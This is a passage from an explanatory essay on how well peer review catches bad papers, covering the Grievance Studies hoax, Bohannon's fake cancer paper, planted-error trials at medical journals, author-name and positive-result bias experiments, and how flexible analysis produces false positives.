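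The two men conceded that this proved little about gender studies. They joined Helen Pluckrose, a humanities scholar, for a more ambitious attempt. The three described it in *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), an essay in Areo, the online magazine Pluckrose ran. "Grievance studies" was their name for gender studies, critical race theory, fat studies and similar fields, which they thought put political complaints ahead of truth. They decided to submit almost exclusively to ranked, peer-reviewed journals and never to pay a fee. If an editor or reviewer asked whether a paper was a hoax, the three would admit it.

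They wrote 20 papers in ten months. By the time they published their account in October 2018, journals had accepted seven and published four of those seven. Seven more were unresolved, including four that journals had returned too late to be resubmitted. The authors had given up on the other six.

Editors rejected the first hoax papers without sending them to reviewers. Al-Gharbi describes these papers as junk that strung together the right buzzwords. By November 2017 the three had concluded that well-regarded journals would not publish obvious hoaxes, and they say they had been wrong to think some might. They then began asking what the journals would publish.

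For their later papers, James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian started from a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical and searched the literature for arguments to support it. The citations were all real. They studied the fields' language and customs, and after a few months editors were sending 94.4% of their papers to reviewers.

Rejections now became useful to the hoaxers. *Men and Masculinities* reviewed and rejected a paper about Hooters, an American restaurant chain known for its scantily dressed waitresses, and a revised version later appeared in *Sex Roles*. A reviewer of another paper suggested a new technical term, "transhysteria", which the hoaxers adopted. A reviewer for *Porn Studies* correctly pointed out that it makes no sense to run statistics on four participants, but also asked the hoaxers to write more about their own "voyage of self-discovery", a request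 closer to the kind of scholarship they were criticizing.

Lagerspetz found 37 reviews of 11 manuscripts in the correspondence that the three hoaxers had put online. The reviews averaged 1,037 words and together contained 97 suggestions for further reading. One manuscript received six reviews before a journal accepted it, and one of its reviewers remarked that authors rarely responded to comments so conscientiously. In Lagerspetz's view, the project ended up testing whether three people trained in mathematics, philosophy and history could learn to write a credible paper in a neighbouring field.

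Schön and Stapel had also satisfied reviewers' requests, but by inventing results. Revising an argument to meet an objection may really improve it, even if the author wrote it as a joke. *"The Grievance Studies Affair" Project* (2020), Lagerspetz's longer study in English, concludes that the boundary between a hoax and a seriously written paper gradually blurred.

### How outsiders exposed the "Dog Park" paper

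The project ended early because of a paper in *Gender, Place and Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography. The paper's supposed author, Helen Wilson, claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours in the dog parks of Portland, Oregon, watching dogs mount one another and recording how their owners reacted. She concluded that rape was condoned in the parks and that people could learn something from them about men's sexual violence. One reviewer called the paper "incredibly innovative", and the journal chose it as one of 12 lead articles for its 25th anniversary.

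Lagerspetz reports that reviewers asked for more detail on how Wilson had collected her fieldwork data, and that the hoaxers made up a fuller description for the next version.

Readers outside the field were more skeptical. A Twitter account called Real Peer Review, which mocks shoddy scholarship, drew attention to the paper, and a writer for the magazine *Reason* said it was so absurd that he hoped it was a hoax. A reporter for the website Campus Reform then tried to contact Wilson's colleagues at the Portland Ungendering Research Initiative and couldn't find any. She also asked the few universities that offered doctorates in feminist studies, but none could confirm that Wilson had studied there. The journal asked Wilson to prove her identity and published a formal expression of concern. The three confessed to the *Wall Street Journal* in early August 2018, after it took up the story.

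The paper's absurdity made people suspicious, but it was exposed because its author did not exist. Lagerspetz takes the episode as a sign that researchers usually uncover fraud sooner or later. The episode is weak evidence for that, because most fabricators work at real universities under their own names. Two of the other published papers appeared under the name of Richard Baldwin, a real academic who had lent his name to the hoaxers, so a reporter who checked on him would have found that both he and his college existed.

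### Invented data and plain argument

The seven accepted papers asked reviewers to trust the authors to very different degrees.

| Paper | Journal | Main claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog Park" | *Gender, Place and Culture* | Dog parks condone rape and reveal human attitudes to it | Invented data |
| "Hooters" | *Sex Roles* | Men go to such restaurants to enjoy male dominance | Invented data |
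| "Dildos" | *Sexuality and Culture* | Using certain sex toys would make straight men less transphobic | Invented data |
| "Fat Bodybuilding" | *Fat Studies* | Bodybuilding should make room for displays of fat bodies | Argument |
| "Hoax on Hoaxes 2" | *Hypatia* | Hoaxes against social justice scholarship are unethical | Argument |
| "Feminist Mein Kampf" | *Affilia* | Feminists should unite around the most oppressed women | Argument |
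| "Moon Meetings" | *Journal of Poetry Therapy* | None that is clear | Poems and invented reminiscences |

The first three papers are weak evidence about the fields concerned. In a *Slate* article quoted by Hot Air (2018), the journalist Daniel Engber argued that the same trick would have worked in almost any empirical discipline, because peer review offers hardly any protection against made-up data. The frauds of Schön and Stapel support his argument. Reviewers could still have asked whether the conclusions followed from the data.

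Invented data may also have helped the papers get accepted. In *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, Cole (2021) counts five papers with falsified data among the 20. Journals accepted three of those five (60%) and four of the other 15 (27%). Al-Gharbi sees this as a healthy preference for claims with evidence behind them. That may be right, but the numbers are very small. If journals had accepted seven of the 20 papers at random, they would have accepted at least three of the five with falsified data about 21% of the time.

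The papers that contained only argument are a fairer test because reviewers had everything they needed to judge them, so Boghossian and Nagel's reply to Fish applies. The results are mixed. "Hoax on Hoaxes 2" defends a view that many people sincerely hold. An earlier version made the much stranger claim that it is wrong to hoax journals that favour social justice but a moral duty to hoax those whose findings people use against it. The *Journal of Gender Studies* rejected that version without review.

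The hoaxers' strongest example is a paper that no journal had yet accepted. "Feminist Astronomy" proposed that astronomers should correct the sexism of their science by adding feminist and queer astrology, including horoscopes. *Women's Studies International Forum* invited the hoaxers to revise and resubmit it, and one reviewer thought it held "much promise". A reviewer can know that astrology doesn't work without trusting anyone. Even Cole, one of the project's most persistent critics, agrees that the idea was ludicrous.

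Lindsay wrote "Moon Meetings" in under six hours with the help of an online generator of teenage poetry, and the journal accepted it without asking for changes. But Lagerspetz classes it as a literary text and found that it went through no peer review, so its acceptance isn't evidence that reviewers failed.

### Testing the hoaxers' conclusions

The three said that most scholarship was sound and that their results did not show that academia, or every scholar of gender or race, was corrupt. But they also wrote in Areo that "just about anything can be made to work" if it fits the field's moral views and shows knowledge of its literature. They called the seven papers the tip of the iceberg and asked universities to review whole areas of study, from gender studies to sociology and anthropology.

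Most of the submissions weren't accepted, which is the first difficulty with the claim that journals would take "just about anything". In the published records, Lagerspetz counted 28 submissions of 19 manuscripts. Of the 21 submissions that received a final decision, 14 were rejected and 7 accepted. Lindsay later said on Twitter that there had been 48 attempts at 29 journals. The success rate was therefore 33% of final decisions or 15% of all attempts. The lower figure is a little unfair to the hoaxers, since it seems to include the clumsy early papers and counts submissions that never got a final answer.

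The journals that accepted a hoax paper tended to be less prominent. Lagerspetz compared their impact factors, which measure how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The average was 0.891 for journals that accepted a paper and 1.583 for those that rejected one. This difference isn't evidence that the more prominent journals recognised the papers as bad, because such journals usually reject a larger share of all submissions.

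The acceptances did not match the list of fields that the hoaxers condemned. Most of the seven accepted papers were about gender or sexuality, and none was mainly about race. Al-Gharbi notes that no journal of race studies or sociology accepted any of the hoax papers. He quotes a count by the UCLA sociologist Gabriel Rossman, in which sociology journals rejected all six papers they received, while journals of gender and cultural studies accepted or invited revisions of 11 out of 15.

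Rossman concluded from the nearest thing to a comparison in the project that the problem lay with fields whose names end in "studies". Al-Gharbi offers another explanation, that the three hoaxers had learned to write like gender scholars but not like sociologists. American sociology journals favour statistics, and the hoaxers sent them mostly theory. If this explanation is right, the sociology journals' rejections don't show that sociology has higher standards.

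The hoaxers thought the reviewers' comments were even more revealing than the acceptances, and some of them are strange. A reviewer for *Fat Studies* objected to the phrase "final frontier" because it implied colonial expansion and genocide. The two experts who reviewed a paper on giving a feminist AI control over humanity asked the authors only to shorten it and follow the journal's style.

Other comments reflect less badly on the journals than they seem to, because reviewers and editors tend to be polite when they reject papers. The editor who rejected the Hooters paper at *Men and Masculinities* called its material "certainly interesting". A reviewer for *Feminist Theory* was extremely sympathetic to the argument and politics of "Feminist Mein Kampf" but still recommended against publishing it.

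Some of the journals' reported decisions are also disputed. Phipps (2018), in *What the 'grievance studies' hoax is really about*, says that editors at one journal told her they had rejected a paper without review, although the hoaxers reported an invitation to revise it. She also objects to the hoaxers' description of *Hypatia* as warm towards a paper on classroom teaching that it had turned down three times. The hoaxers' own list records these as three decisions to "reject and resubmit", which allowed another submission but were hardly warm.

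### Whether the papers were as absurd as people said

Most people who heard about the project read the hoaxers' summaries rather than the papers. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), three gender scholars at the London School of Economics, were among the first to compare the two. They found that the Hooters paper claimed to draw on 99 visits and 10,000 minutes of recorded conversation, and that its conclusions were modest and had plenty of caveats. They asked why a reviewer would have called the data worthless if the data had been real.

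In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023), Geoff Cole, a cognitive scientist at the University of Essex with no stake in gender studies, compared the hoaxers' descriptions of several more papers with the papers themselves. The hoaxers repeatedly said that in "Dog Park" they recommended training men like dogs, and Pluckrose mentioned electric collars on television, but they wrote in the paper that the dog training was "purely metaphorical". They described the Hooters paper as an attack on men's attraction to women, but the customers in it make crude and violent sexual remarks about the waitresses, which many readers would find objectionable whatever their politics.

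Cole found the largest gap between the hoaxers' descriptions and their actual papers in those based on Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Boghossian and Lindsay told the podcaster Joe Rogan that they had more or less replaced "Jews" with "white men" in one that a journal accepted. Lindsay then said that they had replaced references to Hitler's movement with "intersectional feminism". Cole ran the accepted paper through two plagiarism checkers, one of which found a similarity of 0.2% and the other none. The phrase "intersectional feminism" appears four times, never in a sentence taken from Hitler. The paper shares five general ideas with the original chapter, such as the need to avoid half-measures, but these would suit almost any political manifesto. The hoaxers started from Hitler's text but changed it so much that the accepted paper contained nothing recognisably Nazi.

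Cole is sometimes too generous to the papers. The paper on classroom teaching suggested inviting white students to sit on the floor or wear light chains to experience a simulated injustice. Cole stresses that this was voluntary and compares it to a school trip to a cotton mill where pupils can crawl under the machinery. But students may feel less free to refuse when the person inviting them has singled them out by race and also marks their work. Cole makes a stronger point when he notes that the hoaxers later described the proposal as chaining students to the floor.

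He also criticises the claim that seven papers in a year would be enough for tenure at many universities. The three worked about 155 hours a week between them, with private funding, and did none of the research they described. "Dog Park" alone supposedly took a year of fieldwork. The comparison with tenure was misleading, though his estimate that they were equivalent to 84 ordinary academics shouldn't be taken too literally, because it is based only on the time academics spend writing papers.

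Cole and the hoaxers had an earlier exchange about what makes a paper a hoax. *Fat Studies* had retracted "Fat Bodybuilding" after the confession. In *Why the "Hoax" Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated*, Cole (2020) argued that the journal should restore it because the authors' private beliefs have no bearing on whether their argument is any good. Boghossian and Nagel had used the same principle against Fish, but here it favoured the journal, because if editors should judge only the argument, they have not necessarily failed when they publish one that its author doesn't believe.

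In *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian (2021) agreed that readers should not think of the project as a set of hoaxes and that the journal should reinstate the paper, but they defended their methods. By Cole's account of their reply, they said that a true hoax is almost entirely nonsense, like Sokal's, whereas they had imitated what the fields already published. They compared themselves to security testers who try to get fake passports through border control. They also defended the invented data, including Wilson's claim to have examined 10,000 dogs in three parks in one year, as a test of whether reviewers would notice something preposterous.

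Cole answered that 10,000 dogs in 1,000 hours is only ten an hour, and that two real biologists had spent a year studying when dogs mate. Six minutes per dog sounds rushed if Wilson was also questioning the owners about their sexuality, but not so implausible that a reviewer should have suspected fraud. He added that reviewers, unlike border guards checking for fake passports, aren't looking for fake data.

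His main complaint was that the hoaxers had never checked whether anyone else found their ideas ludicrous. He and a colleague showed 400 adults the hoaxers' own one-sentence summary of "Fat Bodybuilding". Only 9.8% called it ludicrous, and most agreed with it. This is a good reply to the claim that only an ideologue could accept the idea, but it doesn't show that the paper was good scholarship. The adults did not read the paper, and people can agree with a badly argued conclusion.

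The three made their case harder to prove by giving up the word "hoax". They argued that their papers were bad and closely resembled the rest of the literature, so the literature was bad too. Acceptance by a journal supports only the claim of resemblance. To show that the papers were bad, they needed to examine the arguments, and they could have done that just as well with papers that other people had written in earnest. Al-Gharbi thinks the right way to criticise these fields, in principle, would have been to pick prominent or widely cited papers and show that they share the same flaws. He suggests that the hoaxers didn't do this because they had found that scholars in these fields tended to dismiss outside critics as not understanding the work, which is harder to say about someone whose papers the same scholars have just accepted.

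### What a hoax can establish

A hoax paper is like a fake passport that gets through a border crossing. It proves only that this can happen there, which is still worth knowing, particularly if officials have said it never could. Sokal proved that an author with the right credentials and sympathies could get elementary errors about mathematics into *Social Text*. The later project proved that three outsiders could learn, in less than a year and with reviewers' help, to place papers they didn't believe in several peer-reviewed journals.

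Neither hoax can show that one field is worse than another, because nobody sent comparable papers to other fields. The hoaxers also didn't send sincere papers to the same journals, so it is impossible to say whether those journals treated the fakes differently. According to Cole, the three said they had no control group because producing rigorous scholarship would have taken several months.

A proper comparison would also need far more submissions. If journals in one field accept a third of bad papers and journals in another accept a quarter, a researcher would need about 460 submissions to each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The hoaxers received 21 final decisions in total. The papers would have to be equally bad as well, and it isn't obvious how to ensure that across subjects as different as feminist theory and crystallography.

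The limited evidence from other fields gives little reason to single out the humanities. John Bohannon sent a deliberately flawed paper to open-access science journals, and most of those that reached a decision accepted it. Lagerspetz mentions the Bogdanoff twins, whose work in respected physics journals people often cite as the counterpart to Sokal's hoax. In *Hoaxes in general* (2018), Daniel, a blogger who has written a book about fraud, goes further and argues that how easily people can deceive a system is little indication of how well it works otherwise. This is convincing for invented data, since a field may do excellent work and still rely on trust. It is less convincing when an argument's flaws are visible in the paper itself, because finding them is part of a reviewer's job.

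The hoaxers had a different defence when Peter Boghossian's university, Portland State, found in December 2018 that he should have sought approval from its ethics board. Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019) argues that the project was a quality assurance audit, which would have been pointless if the people being audited had known about it. The university decided that the project was a systematic investigation and therefore research. The point about secrecy is fair, and an audit doesn't need a control group either. But an audit's findings apply only to the journals tested, and the hoaxers wanted to draw conclusions about entire disciplines.

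## Experiments that test what reviewers notice

Experimenters who send the same manuscript to hundreds of reviewers can learn much more about how reviewers usually perform than a hoaxer who gets a bad paper into a journal. Some plant errors in the manuscript, while others leave the content alone and change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the author's name.

### Planted errors

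Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. They also removed the authors' names and changed the titles. The trials were about everyday matters such as medical records, so reviewers from any specialty could follow them.

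On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. They most often noticed biased randomisation, in which something other than chance influenced who got the treatment, so the groups may have differed from the start. They were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

Unlike Schön's referees, the *BMJ* reviewers could have found all of these errors on the page.

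Fiona Godlee and two colleagues had run a similar test at the same journal. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, half mentioned two weaknesses or fewer, and nobody mentioned more than five. Godlee's team summarised the test in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* and published it in full in 1998.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a manuscript about a fictitious trial of a migraine drug, put ten major errors in it, and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

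Schroter's reviewers knew the paper was a test, so they might not have tried as hard as usual. Godlee's experiment gives some reassurance, because one group of its reviewers thought they had received an ordinary submission, and their performance did not differ significantly from that of the others.

The volunteers may also have been better than average. An earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), found that only 48% of the 1,256 reviewers considered were eligible and agreed to take part. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67). If the people who never volunteered resembled the dropouts, the true average would be lower still.

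A few reviewers worked out that the papers came from published articles. Some assumed the papers were therefore good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with them and so checked them more closely. The researchers doubted that this changed the overall result much.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones authors make themselves. Schroter, Glasziou and Heneghan avoided this problem in *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?* by studying 51 consecutive trials that the *BMJ* had published in 2006. They checked whether each paper described its treatment well enough for a doctor to use it, and whether anyone had raised the matter during review. Reviewers and editors had missed most of the inadequate descriptions, though this is a less serious failing than overlooking biased randomisation.

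### Whether reviewers stopped after the first fatal flaw

A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list every other error. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, says she reviewed a paper with eight planted errors in a *BMJ* test that sounds like Godlee's. She wrote that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report, but they never asked. She thinks the journal's staff saw reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors, whereas she sees it as one of interpretation and judgement.

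She is right that these tests may underestimate what some reviewers noticed, as Schroter and her colleagues accept. But the objection applies only to reviewers who recommended rejection. Those willing to see the paper published had no reason to stop early, and they found fewer errors. In Schroter's test, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. In Baxt's test, reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%.

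Reviewers' recommendations are a fairer measure, because a reviewer like Greenhalgh gets full credit for rejecting the paper. By this measure the *BMJ* reviewers did much better. Of those who reviewed at least two of the papers, 70% recommended rejecting the first. Some of the other 30% presumably asked for major revisions, which is reasonable for a fixable paper, though the researchers thought these papers were bad enough to reject.

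At least one of two such reviewers would usually recommend rejection. If they judge independently, the chance that neither does is 0.3², or 9%. Peer review is therefore fairly good at stopping a paper with nine major errors, but most false papers are not that bad. If a paper has only one serious error and each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it, both will miss it about half the time (0.7² = 49%). Greenhalgh's objection doesn't apply here, because there is no second flaw they could have found instead.

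### Attempts to make reviewers better

Schroter and her colleagues designed their trial to test whether training helps. After the first paper, they invited one group to a full-day workshop, posted a self-taught course to another and gave a third no training. The table shows how many of the nine major errors each group then found.

| Group | Second paper, 2–3 months after training | Third paper, about 6 months later |
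|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught course | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find almost one more error in the second paper. By the third, the advantage had shrunk to about half an error and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for baseline scores and multiple comparisons. The untrained group found over half an error more in the third paper than in the second, possibly only because the third paper's errors were easier to spot.

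However, trained reviewers recommended rejection more often. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. An editor might value this more than finding one extra error, but the study did not include a sound paper, so its results don't show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a later summary of ten trials up to April 2022, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. That conclusion rests entirely on Schroter's trial.

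*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of randomised trials at medical journals. Giving reviewers a checklist did not improve the final manuscripts. Telling reviewers that others would learn their names made their reports slightly better. It also roughly halved the odds that they would recommend rejection, perhaps because people are reluctant to sign a harsh report.

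Adding a statistician to the review was the most promising remedy. Across two trials, this raised the quality of the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. The trials were small, with 105 manuscripts analysed between them, and the score measured how clearly and fully the authors reported their research, so a paper could score well and still be wrong.

Other evidence suggests that the right training matters more than long experience. A study of 286 pairs of reviews, reported in the Peer Review Congress's abstracts, found that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reports. The number of papers a reviewer refereed in a year made no detectable difference, and older reviewers wrote worse reports than younger ones.

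Journals had not made it easy for reviewers to focus on methods. In the same collection, a survey of medical editors found that 97% considered rigorous methods important when deciding what to publish. But only 33% of their review forms covered important aspects of study design, and 7% covered how researchers made their measurements. Many journals have adopted more detailed forms since then, in the 1990s, though the disappointing results for checklists suggest that better forms wouldn't have helped much.

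### Bohannon's spoof

John Bohannon, a biologist and journalist, tested whether journals would use reviewers at all. In 2013 he submitted versions of a fake cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, which let anyone read their articles free and often charge the author instead. He described the results in *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in Science. One version listed its author as "Ocorrafoo Cobange" of the Wassee Institute of Medicine in Asmara, but neither the author nor the institute existed.

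Each version claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, and that larger doses worked better. But the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose, even though the largest dose was 100,000 times the smallest. This was because, according to the methods section, Bohannon's imaginary researchers had dissolved the chemical in a liquid containing a lot of alcohol, which is toxic to cells, but had given no alcohol to the untreated cells used for comparison. Bohannon thought that anyone who knew more than school chemistry and could read a basic graph should have seen that the results were meaningless.

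By the time *Science* published its reporter's article, 157 journals had accepted his fake paper and 98 had rejected it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Another 29 journals seemed to be defunct, and 20 were still considering it. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper.

Bohannon's test is weaker evidence about reviewers than it sounds, because most of the decisions involved no peer review. According to a news report in BMJ (2013), reviewers' comments recognised the flaws in only 36 of the 304 submissions. Bohannon found signs of any review at only 106 journals, so reviewers recognised the problem at about a third of those. Editors still accepted 16 of the 36 papers, so better reviewing would not have helped at those 16 journals.

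Many of the journals that accepted the paper were probably predatory, meaning they charge authors fees and publish nearly anything. *Stress testing journals* (Cobey, Rice and colleagues, 2020) divides Bohannon's results between journals presumed to be predatory, which accepted 84 of 121 papers (69%), and open-access journals presumed to be legitimate, which accepted 64 of 167 (38%). The second figure is more troubling. The Directory of Open Access Journals, which is supposed to list only legitimate journals, made all its members reapply.

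Some readers took the test as proof that open-access publishing was worse than subscription publishing. Hackett, Moulton and Raff (2013) object that Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals. Their editorial, *Passing the test*, appeared in an open-access journal that had rejected the spoof. Bohannon told Retraction Watch that he had considered including subscription journals and agreed that the lack of a control group was a limitation.

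Cobey and her colleagues did include subscription journals in their own test five years later, but they tested whether journals would accept a paper that had already been published. They sent 602 medical journals a paper from *Nature*, about half of them in *Nature*'s page layout. Of the 308 journals that replied within about a month, 291 rejected the paper, 13 asked for revisions and only four, all presumed predatory, accepted it. No subscription journal or legitimate open-access journal accepted it.

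Fewer than half of the rejections mentioned plagiarism or another ethical problem, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The paper was about predatory publishing, and many medical journals would have rejected it as off-topic without noticing what was wrong with it.

### The author's name

In the early 1980s the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 articles to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months before. They chose one article from each of 12 leading journals, all by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, and replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. The reviewers could see the invented names, since these journals normally showed reviewers who had written a paper.

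*Blind Review Blindly Reviewing itself* (Organizations and Markets, 2013) includes the abstract of their 1982 article. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission, so nine articles went through review. The journals rejected eight, and 16 of the 18 referees recommended against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

People often cite Peters and Ceci's study as proof that reviewers favour prestigious authors. That may be what happened, but the journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. At that rate, there was a 44% chance that they would reject at least eight of the nine articles even if they treated them like any others. Peters and Ceci also didn't resubmit the same articles under famous names for comparison. Referees might have rejected those too, perhaps because the findings were no longer new.

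The complaints about methods are harder to dismiss. Either the articles had serious flaws that the first reviewers missed or forgave, or the second reviewers saw flaws that weren't there. Reviewers generally disagree so much that each explanation could be true of some articles.

In *Nobel and Novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) compared reviews of the same paper under different author names. They used a new finance paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it, and more than 500 did. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

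The reviewers all read the same paper, but 65% recommended rejection when it carried Inoua's name, 48% when it was anonymous, and 23% when it carried the name of Smith, a Nobel laureate. Compared with anonymity, the laureate's name cut the rejection rate by more than half, and the unknown name raised it. These results make it easier to understand how much Schön gained from Batlogg's reputation.

Readers who have to take a claim on trust can sensibly give some weight to the author's reputation, but a famous author can still make a bad argument. Huber's experiment can't show which reviewers judged the paper correctly, since nobody had established how good it was.

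Bruce and her colleagues found that hiding authors' names from reviewers made no difference to the rejection rate or the quality of reviews. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Huber's result, because the average can stay the same if anonymity hurts famous authors and helps unknown ones. Most papers also have authors who are neither Nobel laureates nor complete unknowns, and their names may have little effect.

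Reviewers can often guess who wrote an anonymous paper. In a study of seven medical journals, reported in the Peer Review Congress's abstracts, hiding the authors' identity worked only about 60% of the time. The reviewers who were successfully blinded tended to have less experience of reviewing and research, so blinding is least likely to work on the specialists an editor most wants.

### Positive results

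Reviewers also seem to check a paper less carefully when they like the result. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a fictitious randomised trial that differed only in whether the treatment made a difference. Both contained the same five planted errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals took part.

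Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the other version 80% of the time. This difference alone would not be very worrying, since a reviewer might think that a treatment that works is more useful to readers. But reviewers also found an average of only 0.41 errors in the positive version, against 0.85 in the other. They gave the positive version higher marks for its methods (8.2 against 7.5 out of 10), although the methods sections were identical.

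Reviewers who read a disappointing result most likely looked for the reason and so found more of the errors. This makes sense when an experiment fails, because bad methods can hide a real effect. But bad methods can also create a false effect, and reviewers didn't look as hard for that. Even the more critical group found fewer than one error in five.

A fabricator like Stapel or Schön can always report a positive result and so avoid the tougher review that honest researchers sometimes face when their results are not positive. The same bias also rewards selective reporting, because reviewers read the chosen result more leniently and it makes a more exciting paper.

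### Equations, brain scans and a good lecturer

Other researchers have tested whether adding impressive but irrelevant material makes an argument more convincing. Most participants were not reviewers, and they read short passages instead of whole papers, so the results are only indirect evidence about peer review.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short descriptions of 18 psychological phenomena, each with an explanation. One phenomenon was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they find it hard to set aside their own knowledge and take someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the observation. Some explanations also included a remark that brain scans had linked the effect to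 circuits in the frontal lobe. The remark explained nothing further, because every mental process involves some part of the brain.

The 81 participants with no training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 to +3. They could tell good explanations from bad, but adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of the bad ones from about −0.7 to about +0.2, while barely changing their rating of the good ones. Twenty-two students who had taken a course in cognitive neuroscience were also fooled. The 48 experts were not, and they rated the good explanations lower when the neuroscience was added.

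Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated the main effect with other students. A related claim is that printing a picture of a brain makes an article more persuasive. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) tested this in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. The words seem to matter much more than the picture, probably because readers mistake them for part of the explanation.

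Kimmo Eriksson found something similar with mathematics in *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012). He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He randomly chose one of the abstracts and added a sentence about a mathematical model, with an equation that had nothing to do with the research. If the equation made no difference, about half the participants should have preferred the abstract with it.

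Among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46% did, compared with 62% in the humanities and social sciences, 64% in medicine and 73% in other subjects such as education. The last two groups had only 16 and 31 people, so their percentages are imprecise. The overall pattern fits Weisberg's, in that people were impressed by a kind of evidence they had not been trained to use.

*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) describes the oldest and best-known experiment of this kind. Donald Naftulin and colleagues hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory and the education of doctors. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority in the field, and coached him to be warm and funny while contradicting himself, inventing words and drawing conclusions that didn't follow. Three audiences, totalling 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators,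 heard the lecture live or on tape. Most rated it favourably, and one claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

The researchers had no second lecture for comparison, so they could not tell how much the delivery had raised the ratings or whether these audiences would have praised almost anyone. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad (2014) showed the original recording to several groups of students and got similarly high ratings. But when asked directly, most of the students said they had not learned anything. They had enjoyed the lecture without being deceived, and the same may be true of many of the professionals in 1973. Dr Fox's audience also had less reason to be critical than a referee, because nobody had asked them to decide whether he was right.

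Knowing the subject helped in some of these experiments. Weisberg's neuroscientists could see that a remark about the frontal lobe added nothing, and Eriksson's scientists were probably used to asking what an equation was for. An editor who worries about this kind of decoration should therefore send the paper to someone in the field it is borrowed from. *Social Text* could have asked a mathematician to check Sokal's set theory.

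Expertise gave reviewers much less protection against being swayed by a famous name or a positive result, even though they were trained to assess the work. Huber's reviewers were researchers judging a finance paper, and Emerson's were regular referees for orthopaedic journals.

Experts can also mistake length for quality in their own field. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues (2025) more than doubled the length of reviews written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, without adding useful information. Other researchers from the conference rated the padded reviews about half a point higher than the originals on a seven-point scale.

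## Published findings that later failed replication

Emerson's experiment with two versions of one trial suggested that reviewers go easier on positive results, and journals print few negative ones. This gives researchers an incentive to keep analysing their data until they find a positive result. Around 2011 many psychologists realised that honest colleagues who did this, using commonly accepted methods, could produce convincing evidence for almost anything. Large teams have since repeated hundreds of published studies to see how often they get the same results.

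### How honest choices produce false results

Testing 20 nonexistent effects at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Few people would run 20 experiments and hide 19 of them, but *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that researchers can easily get a false positive from a single experiment, because they choose when to stop collecting data, which participants to exclude and which measures to report. In about 30 articles from one leading journal, the paper found that some researchers discarded responses slower than one second, while others kept anything up to five seconds. Each rule was defensible, so a researcher could sincerely prefer whichever one made the result significant.

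They simulated experiments with 20 people in each of two groups and no real effect, running each scenario 15,000 times. The table shows how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a statistically significant result.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Report either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
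| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

A researcher would need about 18 independent tests to reach the last figure (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%), but here one experiment and four ordinary decisions are enough.

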